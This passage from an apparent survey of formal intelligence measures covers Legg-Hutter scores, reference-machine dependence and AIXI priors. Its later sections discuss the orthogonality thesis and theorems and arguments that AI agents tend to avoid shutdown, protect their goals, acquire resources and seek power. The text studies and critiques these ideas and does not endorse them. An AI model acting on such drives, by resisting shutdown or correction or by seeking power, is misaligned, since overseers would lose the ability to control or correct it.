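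Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem does not apply to it, though people sometimes cite the theorem against the whole idea of general intelligence. This weighting makes the ranking of agents depend on which environments count as simple, which in turn depends on the choice of reference machine.

### One environment that decides the score

Legg and Hutter knew that the reference machine could affect which of two agents scores higher. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard showed how large the effect can be. In Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, the first result is that for any environment you choose, there is a reference machine that makes every agent's score almost exactly half its value in that environment. The machine works as follows:

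1. The one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment.
2. A program that starts with between 1 and n zeros, followed by a 1, never produces anything.
3. A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs whatever comes next on an ordinary reference machine.

The new machine can still run every program, so it is universal. The chosen environment has a complexity of 1 and a weight of one half. All the others need at least n + 1 extra bits, and with n = 10 their combined weight is less than a thousandth. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue outscores any agent that plays clearly worse chess, however good that agent is at everything else.

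This works only if any universal machine is allowed. Hibbard concluded that an unbiased measure needs some restriction on the machine.

His second result removes the preference for simplicity. It uses finite-state machines, which are environments with a limited number of internal states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. Hibbard proved that every agent gets the same score, equal to the average of the possible rewards, if three conditions hold:

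- All machines with the same number of states have equal weight.
- No machine ever returns to a state it has left.
- The test ends before any machine can run out of new states.

To prove this, Hibbard pairs machines that are identical except for the reward that follows one action in one state. The agent can reach that state only once, and the machines are identical until then, so it cannot know which reward to expect. This is true of every state and action, so no way of choosing actions can do better than average.

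Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the second condition, because some irreversible process is always under way somewhere. The equal weights are less realistic. When all the environments count equally, the past gives no information about the future, so he concluded that a useful measure must favour environments where agents can learn from experience. A journal version, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2009), presents both results.

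As a remedy, he proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language, with numerical actions and observations and with minimum and maximum program lengths. The minimum would prevent a single tiny program from dominating the score. Because the number of environments would be finite, a tester could give harder ones more weight, which is impossible with an infinite list whose weights have a finite total. Numerical operations would make the environments more like the physical world. That seems sensible for a test, but the score would no longer be universal in Legg and Hutter's sense if environments were chosen for their resemblance to our world.

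### Three bits reverse a ranking

It takes much less than Hibbard's machine to change which of two agents wins. In the earlier example with three environments, agent A scored 0.256 and agent B scored 0.216. Suppose a different reference machine exchanges the complexities of the first and third environments:

| Environment | Value of A | Value of B | Old K | New K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
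| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 2 |

A's score falls to about 0.103 and B's rises to about 0.347. Neither agent has changed its behaviour in any environment.

A new reference machine changes any K by no more than a constant, which is usually offered as reassurance, but even the 3-bit constant here can multiply or divide a weight by 8. A 100-bit constant can do so by about 10<sup>30</sup>.

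The choice of machine matters less for prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that weights programs by their length, as AIXI does. When it predicts a computable sequence, it makes at most a constant multiple of the sequence's K mistakes, so a different machine adds only a limited number. The predictor sees what comes next whether or not it guessed correctly, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes and may never correct a false belief about an action it avoids.

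### Bad priors

In 2015 Leike and Hutter used this difference to show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Many of their proofs rely on taking any acceptable set of weights, shrinking them all, and giving the freed weight to a single computable environment. Every environment still has some weight, so the new set is as acceptable as the old one.

Their indifference prior makes every policy optimal for an agent that lives for exactly m steps. The reference machine reads the first m bits of a program as instructions for scrambling the agent's actions. If the agent has two buttons, a 1 swaps them for that step and a 0 leaves them alone. All the scrambling patterns have equal weight, so every environment that rewards pressing left has an equally weighted counterpart that rewards pressing right, and AIXI has no reason to prefer either button. The machine has to be built for a particular lifetime,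 and the proof fails if the agent lives longer.

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a policy that someone else has chosen. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure. AIXI never learns whether the punishment is real, because following the policy produces the same observations either way.

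Suppose AIXI assigns a probability of just over 0.99 to being punished if it disobeys the policy, and expects a value of only 0.05 if it continues to obey. Disobeying could earn the maximum value of 1 if there were no punishment, but its expected value is less than 0.01, so AIXI obeys. It will disobey only if it expects almost nothing from the policy.

The policy must be computable, but it can perform badly. If the task is to predict random-looking bits and the policy gets every third one right, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while an agent that tosses a coin will be right half the time. AIXI succeeds at prediction if it maximizes only the next reward, because threats about the distant future then don't affect it.

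These priors also affect the intelligence scores:

- **AIXI can come near the bottom.** Find AIXI's first action, and construct an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other leads to 1 for ever. Give this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.
- **Doing nothing can come near the top.** With a dogmatic prior that punishes all activity, even the best agent does almost nothing, so an agent that does nothing scores within any chosen margin of the maximum. The same is true of any other computable policy.

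AIXI can lose its top score when it is built with one set of environment weights (its prior) and tested with another. Hibbard suggested in 2008 that an environment designed around AIXI's early actions could let another agent outscore it. An AIXI built with the test weights would choose a different first action and score highest again. AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only on a measure that uses the same prior.

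In the second case, the maximum score might be low, because a dogmatic prior doesn't guarantee high rewards for obedience. The reward used earlier to make any policy optimal avoids this problem, because the agent receives it whenever it does what the policy would do. If an environment that gives the maximum reward for doing nothing has 99% of the weight, doing nothing scores at least 0.99.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds a prior that disables AIXItl, Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on time and program length. AIXItl runs only programs that it can prove don't exaggerate the reward they will earn. Leike's reference machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic while it runs, and would report an impossibly high value if it found one. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves normally. But Gödel showed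 that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can never rule out the false report, and it therefore approves no programs and never acts.

### What remains of optimality

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This gave AIXI another claim to optimality, one that seemed not to depend on weights, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

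To see why, suppose a rival seems to do at least as well as a given policy in every environment. The two must choose different actions after some history. One can construct an environment that produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 for ever if it doesn't. The rival does worse there. The delivery robot's third route, by contrast, was worse than the other two however heavily time was weighted, because the roads and the value of intact parcels were fixed. When every computable environment counts, some environment favours each policy, so the comparison rules out no policy.

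Leike and Hutter then reviewed the other standards that researchers had proposed:

| Standard | What it requires | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest possible value there | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest universal intelligence | It depends on the reference machine |
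| Self-optimisation | Average reward approaches the best possible in every environment | No policy achieves it in all computable environments |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap between the agent's value and the best still available shrinks to zero | No policy achieves it in all computable environments |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of that gap over time shrinks to zero | Some agents achieve it, but AIXI does not |

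No policy can do well in both of Hutter's heaven-and-hell environments, so self-optimisation is impossible. The asymptotic standards avoid this problem by comparing the agent only with what it can still achieve after its past mistakes.

In 2005, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike considers this claim seriously challenged, and he and Hutter describe AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of machine. AIXI still has the top score under its own prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, says that no agent has a higher expected reward under that prior.

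### Exploration and its price

AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, so a bad prior can stop it from testing the beliefs that keep it from exploring. One remedy is to make the agent explore more. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, starts a phase of exploration whenever it expects to learn enough from one. An agent using Thompson sampling, a much older method, picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that environment were real, and then picks again.

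With the dogmatic prior in the example above, about one pick in a hundred would be an environment without the punishment, so the agent would probably disobey eventually. It would then either discover that the threat was empty and could go on to earn more, or receive nothing for the rest of its life because the threat was real.

Leike proved that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's value and the best value still available shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, whatever the prior. This is a form of asymptotic optimality, which he found to be the only standard he reviewed that does not depend on the choice of prior and that some agents meet and others fail.

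However, the standard gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. In a trap where every action earns nothing, every action is optimal, so an agent that enters one meets the standard from then on. An agent that refuses to enter possible traps may fail to meet it, because one of them might contain a large reward. BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to greatly reduce its reward. Performance over any finite period also doesn't count, so an agent could act badly for its first billion steps and still meet the standard.

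An agent loses less reward if it can always recover from its mistakes. Leike shows that in such environments, with suitable discounting, Thompson sampling's total loss compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, an agent might have one button that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, and press the second only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It would lose 10 rewards in the first thousand steps and 20 in the first million. Mistakes in real environments can be irreversible, so exploration solves the problem only in some of them.

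### The search for a natural machine

Another reply is that the bad reference machines are contrived, and that a natural machine would not cause these problems. This is plausible, but it requires a definition of "natural".

One candidate definition counts a machine as natural if it and an ordinary machine can each imitate the other using a short program. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

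Their calculations suggest that a limit on length is also a weak filter. When the dogmatic prior's threshold for disobeying is 0.01, the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with only 7 extra bits. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs roughly enough bits to describe itself, the threshold and the policy. A limit on length would therefore exclude a complicated dogma before a simple one, such as doing nothing.

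In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to avoid starting from any particular machine. He compared a simple computer with one that has a random million-bit string built in. The second computer prints the string when it reads a single 0, and otherwise acts like the first. It can imitate the simple computer with one extra bit, but the simple computer needs about a million bits to imitate it. Unnatural machines like the second should therefore be hard to imitate.

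Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine, making it imitate another universal machine, which would then imitate another, and so on. If the share of time this random walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would measure how natural the machine was.

The walk between machines has no stable set of shares. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines in which the first reads one bit, the second two, the third three, and so on. If all the bits a machine reads are zeros, the walk returns to an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it moves on to the next machine in the chain. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. Multiplying the chances for the whole chain gives about 0.29, so a walk that enters the chain has at least that chance of never leaving it.

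The method does work for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set. Müller argues more generally that any attempt to find a unique machine will meet the same ambiguity, because strings are names for things, and a machine that systematically swaps the names is as good as the original.

People could agree on one machine, as they agree on the length of a metre. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) reviews several proposals. Leonid Levin published one, Gregory Chaitin based another on the programming language LISP, and John Tromp found a universal program in combinatory logic that takes only 425 bits. Bauwens and colleagues know of nobody else who made essential use of Levin's or Chaitin's proposal.

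Agreeing on the weights would make scores comparable, but it would not make the weights correct. Andrey Kolmogorov, after whom K is named, expected the complexities measured by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, which hardly matters for the complexity of *War and Peace*. Levin noted that when complexity appears in an exponent, as it does in Legg and Hutter's weights, a difference of tens of bits is the most one can accept. Bauwens and colleagues make a rough comparison with real programming languages, where an interpreter written in one language for another may take 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

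These figures are upper limits on how much the complexity of any one environment can change. They don't show that two ordinary languages would rank real agents differently, and the theorems prove only that bad machines exist. But nobody has proved that all the machines people would call reasonable rank agents similarly.

### Averaging over machines and learning from data

If no single machine is right, one might average over all of them, but this replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights. Young (2026) studies a predictor that averages this way in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, and proves that the resulting set of possible priors is exactly the set one gets from single machines.

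The new predictor can, however, adjust those weights after seeing examples. If it initially gives the true source of the examples a weight of 2<sup>−50</sup>, its total extra error is less than 50 bits, however many examples it sees. Over 1,000 examples, that averages less than 0.05 bits each. For prediction, then, enough data can make up for a poor starting point. This doesn't remove the dogmatic prior, because an agent that always obeys never sees what happens when it disobeys.

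Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often dismiss the choice of machine as irrelevant, but they accept that it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This is a practical way to obtain weights that suit our world. However, whoever decides which sources are interesting influences the weights, so an agent's rank would still depend on a human choice.

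*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that are part of the universe they predict, and that predict their own actions as well as their observations. This addresses a different weakness of AIXI, which treats itself as separate from the world. The new agents still begin with a prior that favours simple universes, so they still need a standard of simplicity.

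### Beliefs and objectives

The choice of weights combines two questions that are easier to answer separately, namely how likely each environment is and how much performance in it matters. The delivery robot should change its route if floods become more likely, or if its manager begins to value time more highly. Weather records can correct the robot's estimate of the probability of floods, but not the value its manager places on time, because that value is a preference rather than an estimate.

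In Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment includes its rule for rewards, so a single weight covers both how the environment behaves and what it rewards. Giving most of the weight to an environment that rewards agents for doing nothing could express a belief that activity is dangerous or a decision that idleness is good. The scores are the same either way, but evidence could count against the belief and not the decision. Some decision theorists reject the weights even as a guide to belief. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor.

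The two choices come apart in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes a version of AIXI without rewards. Environments produce only observations, and a separate utility function, u, assigns a number to each complete history. The agent follows the policy

π = argmax V(π, ξ, u),

where ξ is the weighted mixture of environments. A designer who has settled on ξ still has to choose u.

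The function u must be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Suppose a discontinuous u assigns 1 − 1/k to pressing a button at step k, and 0 to never pressing it. Waiting one more step before pressing the button always improves the result, but never pressing it gives 0, so there is no optimal policy.

A better reference machine, more data or more exploration might improve ξ, but none helps to choose u. Two agents with the same ξ but opposite utility functions, such as u and 1 − u, would agree on the probability of every outcome of every plan, but each would choose the plan the other considered worst.

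## Whether any level of intelligence can serve any goal, 2008 to 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island, calculate digits of pi or make paperclips, and he thinks any of them could be far more intelligent than a person.

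Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" is also a qualification, and he adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal could be difficult even for people who knew how to build the rest of it.

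The idea resembles one from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. The belief that it is raining makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, reason alone cannot give an agent a new final goal, however many facts it learns. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate action by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without forming those beliefs.

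### Changing only the input

The simplest argument for the thesis uses a planner that maximises expected utility and stores its utility function separately from its predictions and its search for plans. The utility function can then be replaced without changing the rest.

Hay's pet-seeking robot preferred the plan that would probably find a cat, which scored 3.5 against the other plan's 2. Reversing the sign of every utility makes a spider worth 10 and a turtle −10, and changes the scores to −3.5 and −2. The robot now chooses the other plan for its 40% chance of a spider, although its predictions and arithmetic are as good as before.

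This works for any planner that has enough time to search and accepts any utility function it can compute. But real programs often save time with shortcuts that suit one goal. A chess program that can ignore most moves because they lose quickly would need different shortcuts if its goal were to lose. The construction therefore shows that a general planner can serve very different goals, but not that every existing program would work equally well if its goal changed.

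### Means that many goals share

Intelligent machines with very different goals might still behave in some of the same ways. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The systems would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro also expected almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification, though he discussed exceptions.

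Bostrom calls such aims convergent instrumental goals because they help with many final goals in a wide range of situations. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi both need electricity, and neither can continue its work if someone switches it off. Even a modest goal can create a use for more resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use them to keep checking that it has made 32.

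Bostrom also lists exceptions. More intelligence isn't useful to an agent that can rely on good advice, or when acquiring it takes too many resources. For example, a sea squirt larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent might also change its final goals to make a promise credible, if others can see those goals.

### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

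Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this idea. Suppose a robot can switch itself off permanently or go through a doorway into a room. In the room it can stay by a bench, stay by a window or move between them. Each place gives a fixed reward per step, and the robot maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so the single step in the doorway doesn't matter. There are six ways to assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to the other places:

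| Off | Bench | Window | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Window |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Bench |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Window |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Bench |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Off |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Off |

Entering the room is best under four of the six assignments because of a symmetry. If an assignment makes "off" best, swapping the rewards of "off" and the bench gives the bench the highest reward, so the robot should enter the room. Each assignment that makes "off" best has a different partner of this kind, so these assignments can never outnumber those that make entering the room best. Swapping with the window instead gives a second set of partners, so entering the room is best under twice as many assignments as "off" here.

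The general theorem has several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the reward depends only on the state.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for long-run average reward.
- Swapping pairs of states can turn every long-run option in the smaller set into one in the larger set.
- The options in these two sets share no states with any other option that could be uniquely best.

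"Most" means at least half of the ways to rearrange any given set of rewards among the states. In the original paper's small example, the agent can stop in four places, one of which is shutdown. For avoiding shutdown in that example, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this minimum to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot averages 0.5 per step when it is off. In the room it averages two-thirds, because it can choose the better of two places.

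How much the robot values later rewards also matters. If it cares only about its next reward, it compares "off" with the doorway, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward. Another result by Turner and colleagues holds for every discount factor, but it requires a symmetry that fewer environments have.

The theorem is compatible with the earlier proof that any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. Switching off is still the best choice in two rows of the table. The theorem adds that different objectives, even opposite ones, can lead to the same first step. The third and fourth rows rank the three places in opposite orders, yet in both the robot's best first step is through the doorway. The robot ends up in a different place under each objective, but someone who saw only the first step couldn't tell which of the two it had.

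### Would an intelligent agent reconsider its goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They object to its role in the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. That argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that people could not control it. They think this claim requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to reflect on goals. The argument would then be invalid, because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

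Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved Go program. Existing programs play better than any human, but their calculations are limited to the board. To become a threat, the improved program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. They ask why a program that could think of these things couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

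The program could understand that thought without acting on it. It might need to know a lot about what people consider honourable to predict whether a bribe would work. But this kind of planner uses its present utility function to judge every plan, including a plan to change that function, and giving up Go would rarely help it win at Go. Skill at finding means to an end in any subject would then be enough for both parts of the argument, and it is also close to what Legg and Hutter meant by intelligence.

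Müller and Cannon point out that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. They also doubt that moral insight is possible without any motivation. Their evidence shows that some intelligent agents revise their goals, but the orthogonality thesis would be false only if all sufficiently intelligent agents had to do so. People often revise a goal because of something else they already care about. Müller and Cannon describe a general who gives up a battle to win the war, but that general is still pursuing the same end by different means. A machine with many conflicting goals, as people have, might still reconsider some of them, and the thesis gives no reason to think it wouldn't.

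Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, can make a stronger objection. Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings understand better what is right and are more strongly moved to do it. If so, a sufficiently rational paperclip maker would see that its goal was bad and drop it.

Bostrom replies that an agent might be excellent at planning yet lack an ability needed to grasp moral truths fully. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging his life to satisfy it.

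Realists can define intelligence to include moral insight, which makes the thesis false under their definition. But that doesn't settle whether a machine that is very good at achieving its goals will have good ones. To refute Bostrom, they would have to show that skill at planning can't grow beyond some level without moral motivation. A swindler who understands exactly why his victims would object, and uses this to deceive them better, suggests that someone can plan well without moral motivation.

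### Whether random goals favour power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what the agent would probably do. He first separates two claims that Bostrom runs together, that resources would be useful to an agent and that the agent has good reason to pursue them. A billion dollars would be useful to Gallow, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to fetch milk as soon as possible, building better technology first would just delay the milk.

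He then proves that in a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one act would bring more resources. He does find three biases:

- **Less left to chance.** An act with one certain outcome tends to be either very attractive or very unattractive, while a coin toss between two outcomes averages them. With three or more acts available, the certain one is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.
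- **Keeping current desires.** In many simple decisions, an agent whose desires change will later choose something that it now likes less.
- **More choices later.** Suppose an agent sees a new prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. The first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait.

The preference for more choices agrees with the option-keeping theorem, but Gallow shows that it differs from a preference for survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires would tend to play roulette, because doing so may lead to more choices. Killing all humans might also leave an agent with fewer choices, since other agents create decisions for it to make.

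The second bias is also in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument is compatible with Gallow's calculation, which concerns what an agent will usually choose if it judges the future by its present desires.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, plus others. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the set of achievable distributions in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it, and will take some risk to get it. For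 example, if the less powerful position is worth 0.6 to the agent, the more powerful one 0.9 and failure 0, the agent will accept any chance of failure below one in three.

By this standard survival usually increases power, because a living agent that does nothing can often get much the same result as a dead one. In Gallow's roulette, playing gives up the certainty of staying alive, so neither option includes everything the other offers, and the case is not a counterexample. Tarsney concedes that most real choices are like this, so one often can't say which option gives an agent more power without information about its goals. He thinks the idea is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of near-absolute power, which would make almost any outcome available to them.

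Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the theorem of Turner and colleagues to argue against the conclusion they drew from it. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as ones for counting sheep. If the robot in the example above has three sleep modes instead of one "off", each with its own reward, it has five places to stop. A sleep mode then has the highest reward in three-fifths of the assignments, so most assignments favour going to sleep.

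An obvious reply is that a sensible robot would see little difference between the sleep modes and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but notes that it abandons the counting method that the original shutdown result also depends on. A better reply is that most goals people give machines concern the outside world, which a sleeping machine can't affect in any mode. That is plausible, but it relies on knowing which goals people choose, and the theorem was meant to hold without that knowledge.

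### Goals that get in the way of ability

Some goals seem to limit ability. An agent that wants to destroy itself immediately will never learn or build anything. An extremely impatient agent won't spend a day making a tool that would save it a year. Both agents would score badly on a measure of intelligence based on success at convergent instrumental goals.

Bostrom's "more or less" already allows for such cases, and they matter less once capability is separated from what an agent tries to do. The self-destructive agent might find the quickest method where a less able one would fail. But a system that has to learn from experience couldn't become capable while pursuing this goal. Someone would have to train it on another goal first and then change the goal.

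Such a switch may be difficult, because not every system stores its goal separately. Suppose the robot has learned from experience one number for each place: 1.5 for off, 1 for the bench, 2 for the window and 2 for the doorway, which leads to the window. To make the robot avoid the window, an engineer changes the window's number to 0. The doorway's number is still 2, so the robot goes through the doorway. The best place available is then the bench, so it gets 1 instead of the 1.5 it would have got from off. The engineer meant to change only the robot's goal, but also made the robot worse at achieving it.

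The robot can recover by recalculating the doorway's number from the new rewards. A large learned system could need a lot of retraining, and it may be unclear which parts to change. Goals and ability may therefore be hard to separate in a particular design, but this doesn't rule out another design with the same ability and a different goal.

### From possible goals to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis establishes that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it gives no probability for any particular goal. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers who defend the claim that hostile AI is possible and then argue as though they had shown it to be likely.

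The option-keeping theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it counts every rearrangement of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they warn this may be hard. If a designer wants the robot in the first example to switch itself off, and gets the goal right nine times in ten, the robot will switch itself off at least 90% of the time, even though only a third of the assignments favour it. Thorstad makes the same point about people: someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of available crimes doesn't make that person likely to commit one.

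He also distinguishes between finding power useful, pursuing it, and pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Many people would find more money useful and work to earn some, but very few rob banks. To predict that a machine would go to the extreme, one needs to know what else it values and how strongly, which depends on how its developers built and trained it.

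## Judging agents whose goals differ from the test's, 2005 to 2026

If highly able agents can have almost any goal, a test that measures success at only one goal will give some of them misleadingly low scores. A test that counts staples would give zero both to a machine that fills warehouses with paperclips and to one that is switched off. Legg and Hutter's score has the same weakness because, although it covers every computable environment, it counts only reward in each.

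### Reward minimisers and negative intelligence

Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that chooses the plan with the lowest expected reward and so has the lowest possible universal intelligence. Its score is still slightly above zero, because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does. Getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest. Rewards in their version run from 0 to 1, so replacing each reward r with 1 − r would turn the minimiser into a maximiser without changing how it learns or plans.

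Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend the measure to rewards between −1 and 1, where negative rewards are punishments. They define an agent's dual as one that acts as the original would if the sign of every reward were reversed. An environment's dual is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. An agent's value in any environment is therefore the negative of its dual's value in the dual environment.

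For example, suppose an agent chooses twice between a left and a right button. In one environment, each left press earns 0.5 and each right press earns −0.5, and in the dual environment these rewards are reversed.

| Agent | Value if left pays | Value if right pays | Score with weights of 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts left, switches after a punishment | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Its dual: starts left, switches after a reward | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
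| Always left | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The scores are symmetrical only because the environments have equal weights. If the environment that rewards pressing left had a weight of 0.25 and its dual had 0.125, an agent that always pressed left would score 0.125 through luck alone. Alexander and Hutter therefore construct a reference machine on which every program begins with one of two keywords, which work like the reward-reversing bit in the AIQ test. Every environment then has the same complexity as its dual. As with AIQ, an agent's score is the negative of its dual's, and an agent that ignores its rewards scores 0.

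This requirement excludes the reference machines under which an agent that always does nothing scores near the top, since such an agent ignores its rewards. But the keywords can be added to any reference machine, so a symmetrical machine can still give nearly all its weight to chess and the dual of chess.

A negative score makes sense if intelligence means performance. Alexander and Hutter also consider dropping the minus sign, so that the score measures an agent's ability to push reward consistently to either extreme. This version fits better with the orthogonality thesis, though they regard both as equally valid. They compare a reward minimiser to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test. With 20 questions, a guesser has less than one chance in a million of doing that, so the person probably knew the answers. Knowing that an agent's score was negative would also be useful,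 because one could reverse its reward signal to make use of its skill. However, they show that on some symmetrical machines no program can reliably determine the sign.

Taking the absolute value of an agent's overall score helps only agents that want the exact opposite of what the test rewards. A paperclip maker that ignores reward scores 0 either way. An agent that earns 0.8 in half of its environments, by weight, and −0.8 in the other half also scores 0, however skilfully it acts in both.

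### Clips, staples and orders

Three machines each make 100 items a day. The clip maker makes 100 clips whatever the customer orders. The splitter always makes 50 clips and 50 staples. The order-taker makes 100 of whichever item the customer orders. Here are three ways to score them:

| Machine | Staples made on a day when the order is for clips | Average of the clip and staple counts on that day | Items that match the order, averaged over a day of each |
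|---|---|---|---|
| Clip maker | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Splitter | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Order-taker | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The splitter ranks first by staple count. Averaging the two counts gives all three machines the same score, because each makes 100 items and the average doesn't depend on which kind they are. Counting only the items that match the order puts the order-taker first, and the other two tie. A tester who knew that the clip maker's goal was to make only clips might give it 100 as well.

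Universal intelligence is most like counting the items that match the customer's order, with the environment's rewards in place of the order. To score high, an agent must be able to do many things and must accept whichever goal it receives. The clip maker never accepts the order for staples, even though it may be able to make them.

### Weighting the goals

In the third column, both orders count equally. If three-quarters of the orders were for clips, the clip maker would average 75, and if only a quarter were, it would average 25. In both cases, the splitter would average 50 and the order-taker 100.

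The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed weighting goals as well as environments. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, bases the definition on an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as the ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to prior weights on both. One can write a score of this kind as

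Σ p(g, μ) V(π, μ, g),

where g is a goal, p(g, μ) is the weight of that goal in environment μ, and V is how well the agent π achieves it there. The aim was to describe people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised.

A goal-weighted score makes the choice of goals explicit, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula leaves it implicit in the environments. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and that choice can decide which of two agents scores higher, as the example of the clip maker and the splitter shows. Leike and Hutter's results about environment weights apply here too, because a goal-weighted score is also a weighted sum. Weights based on what people ask machines to do would suit a product test, but the score would then measure usefulness to those people, and the clip maker would still do badly if few of them wanted clips.

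Goertzel also proposes an "efficient" version that adjusts the score for the computing resources an agent uses. If the score is simply divided by those resources, a fast random agent can outscore a careful one.

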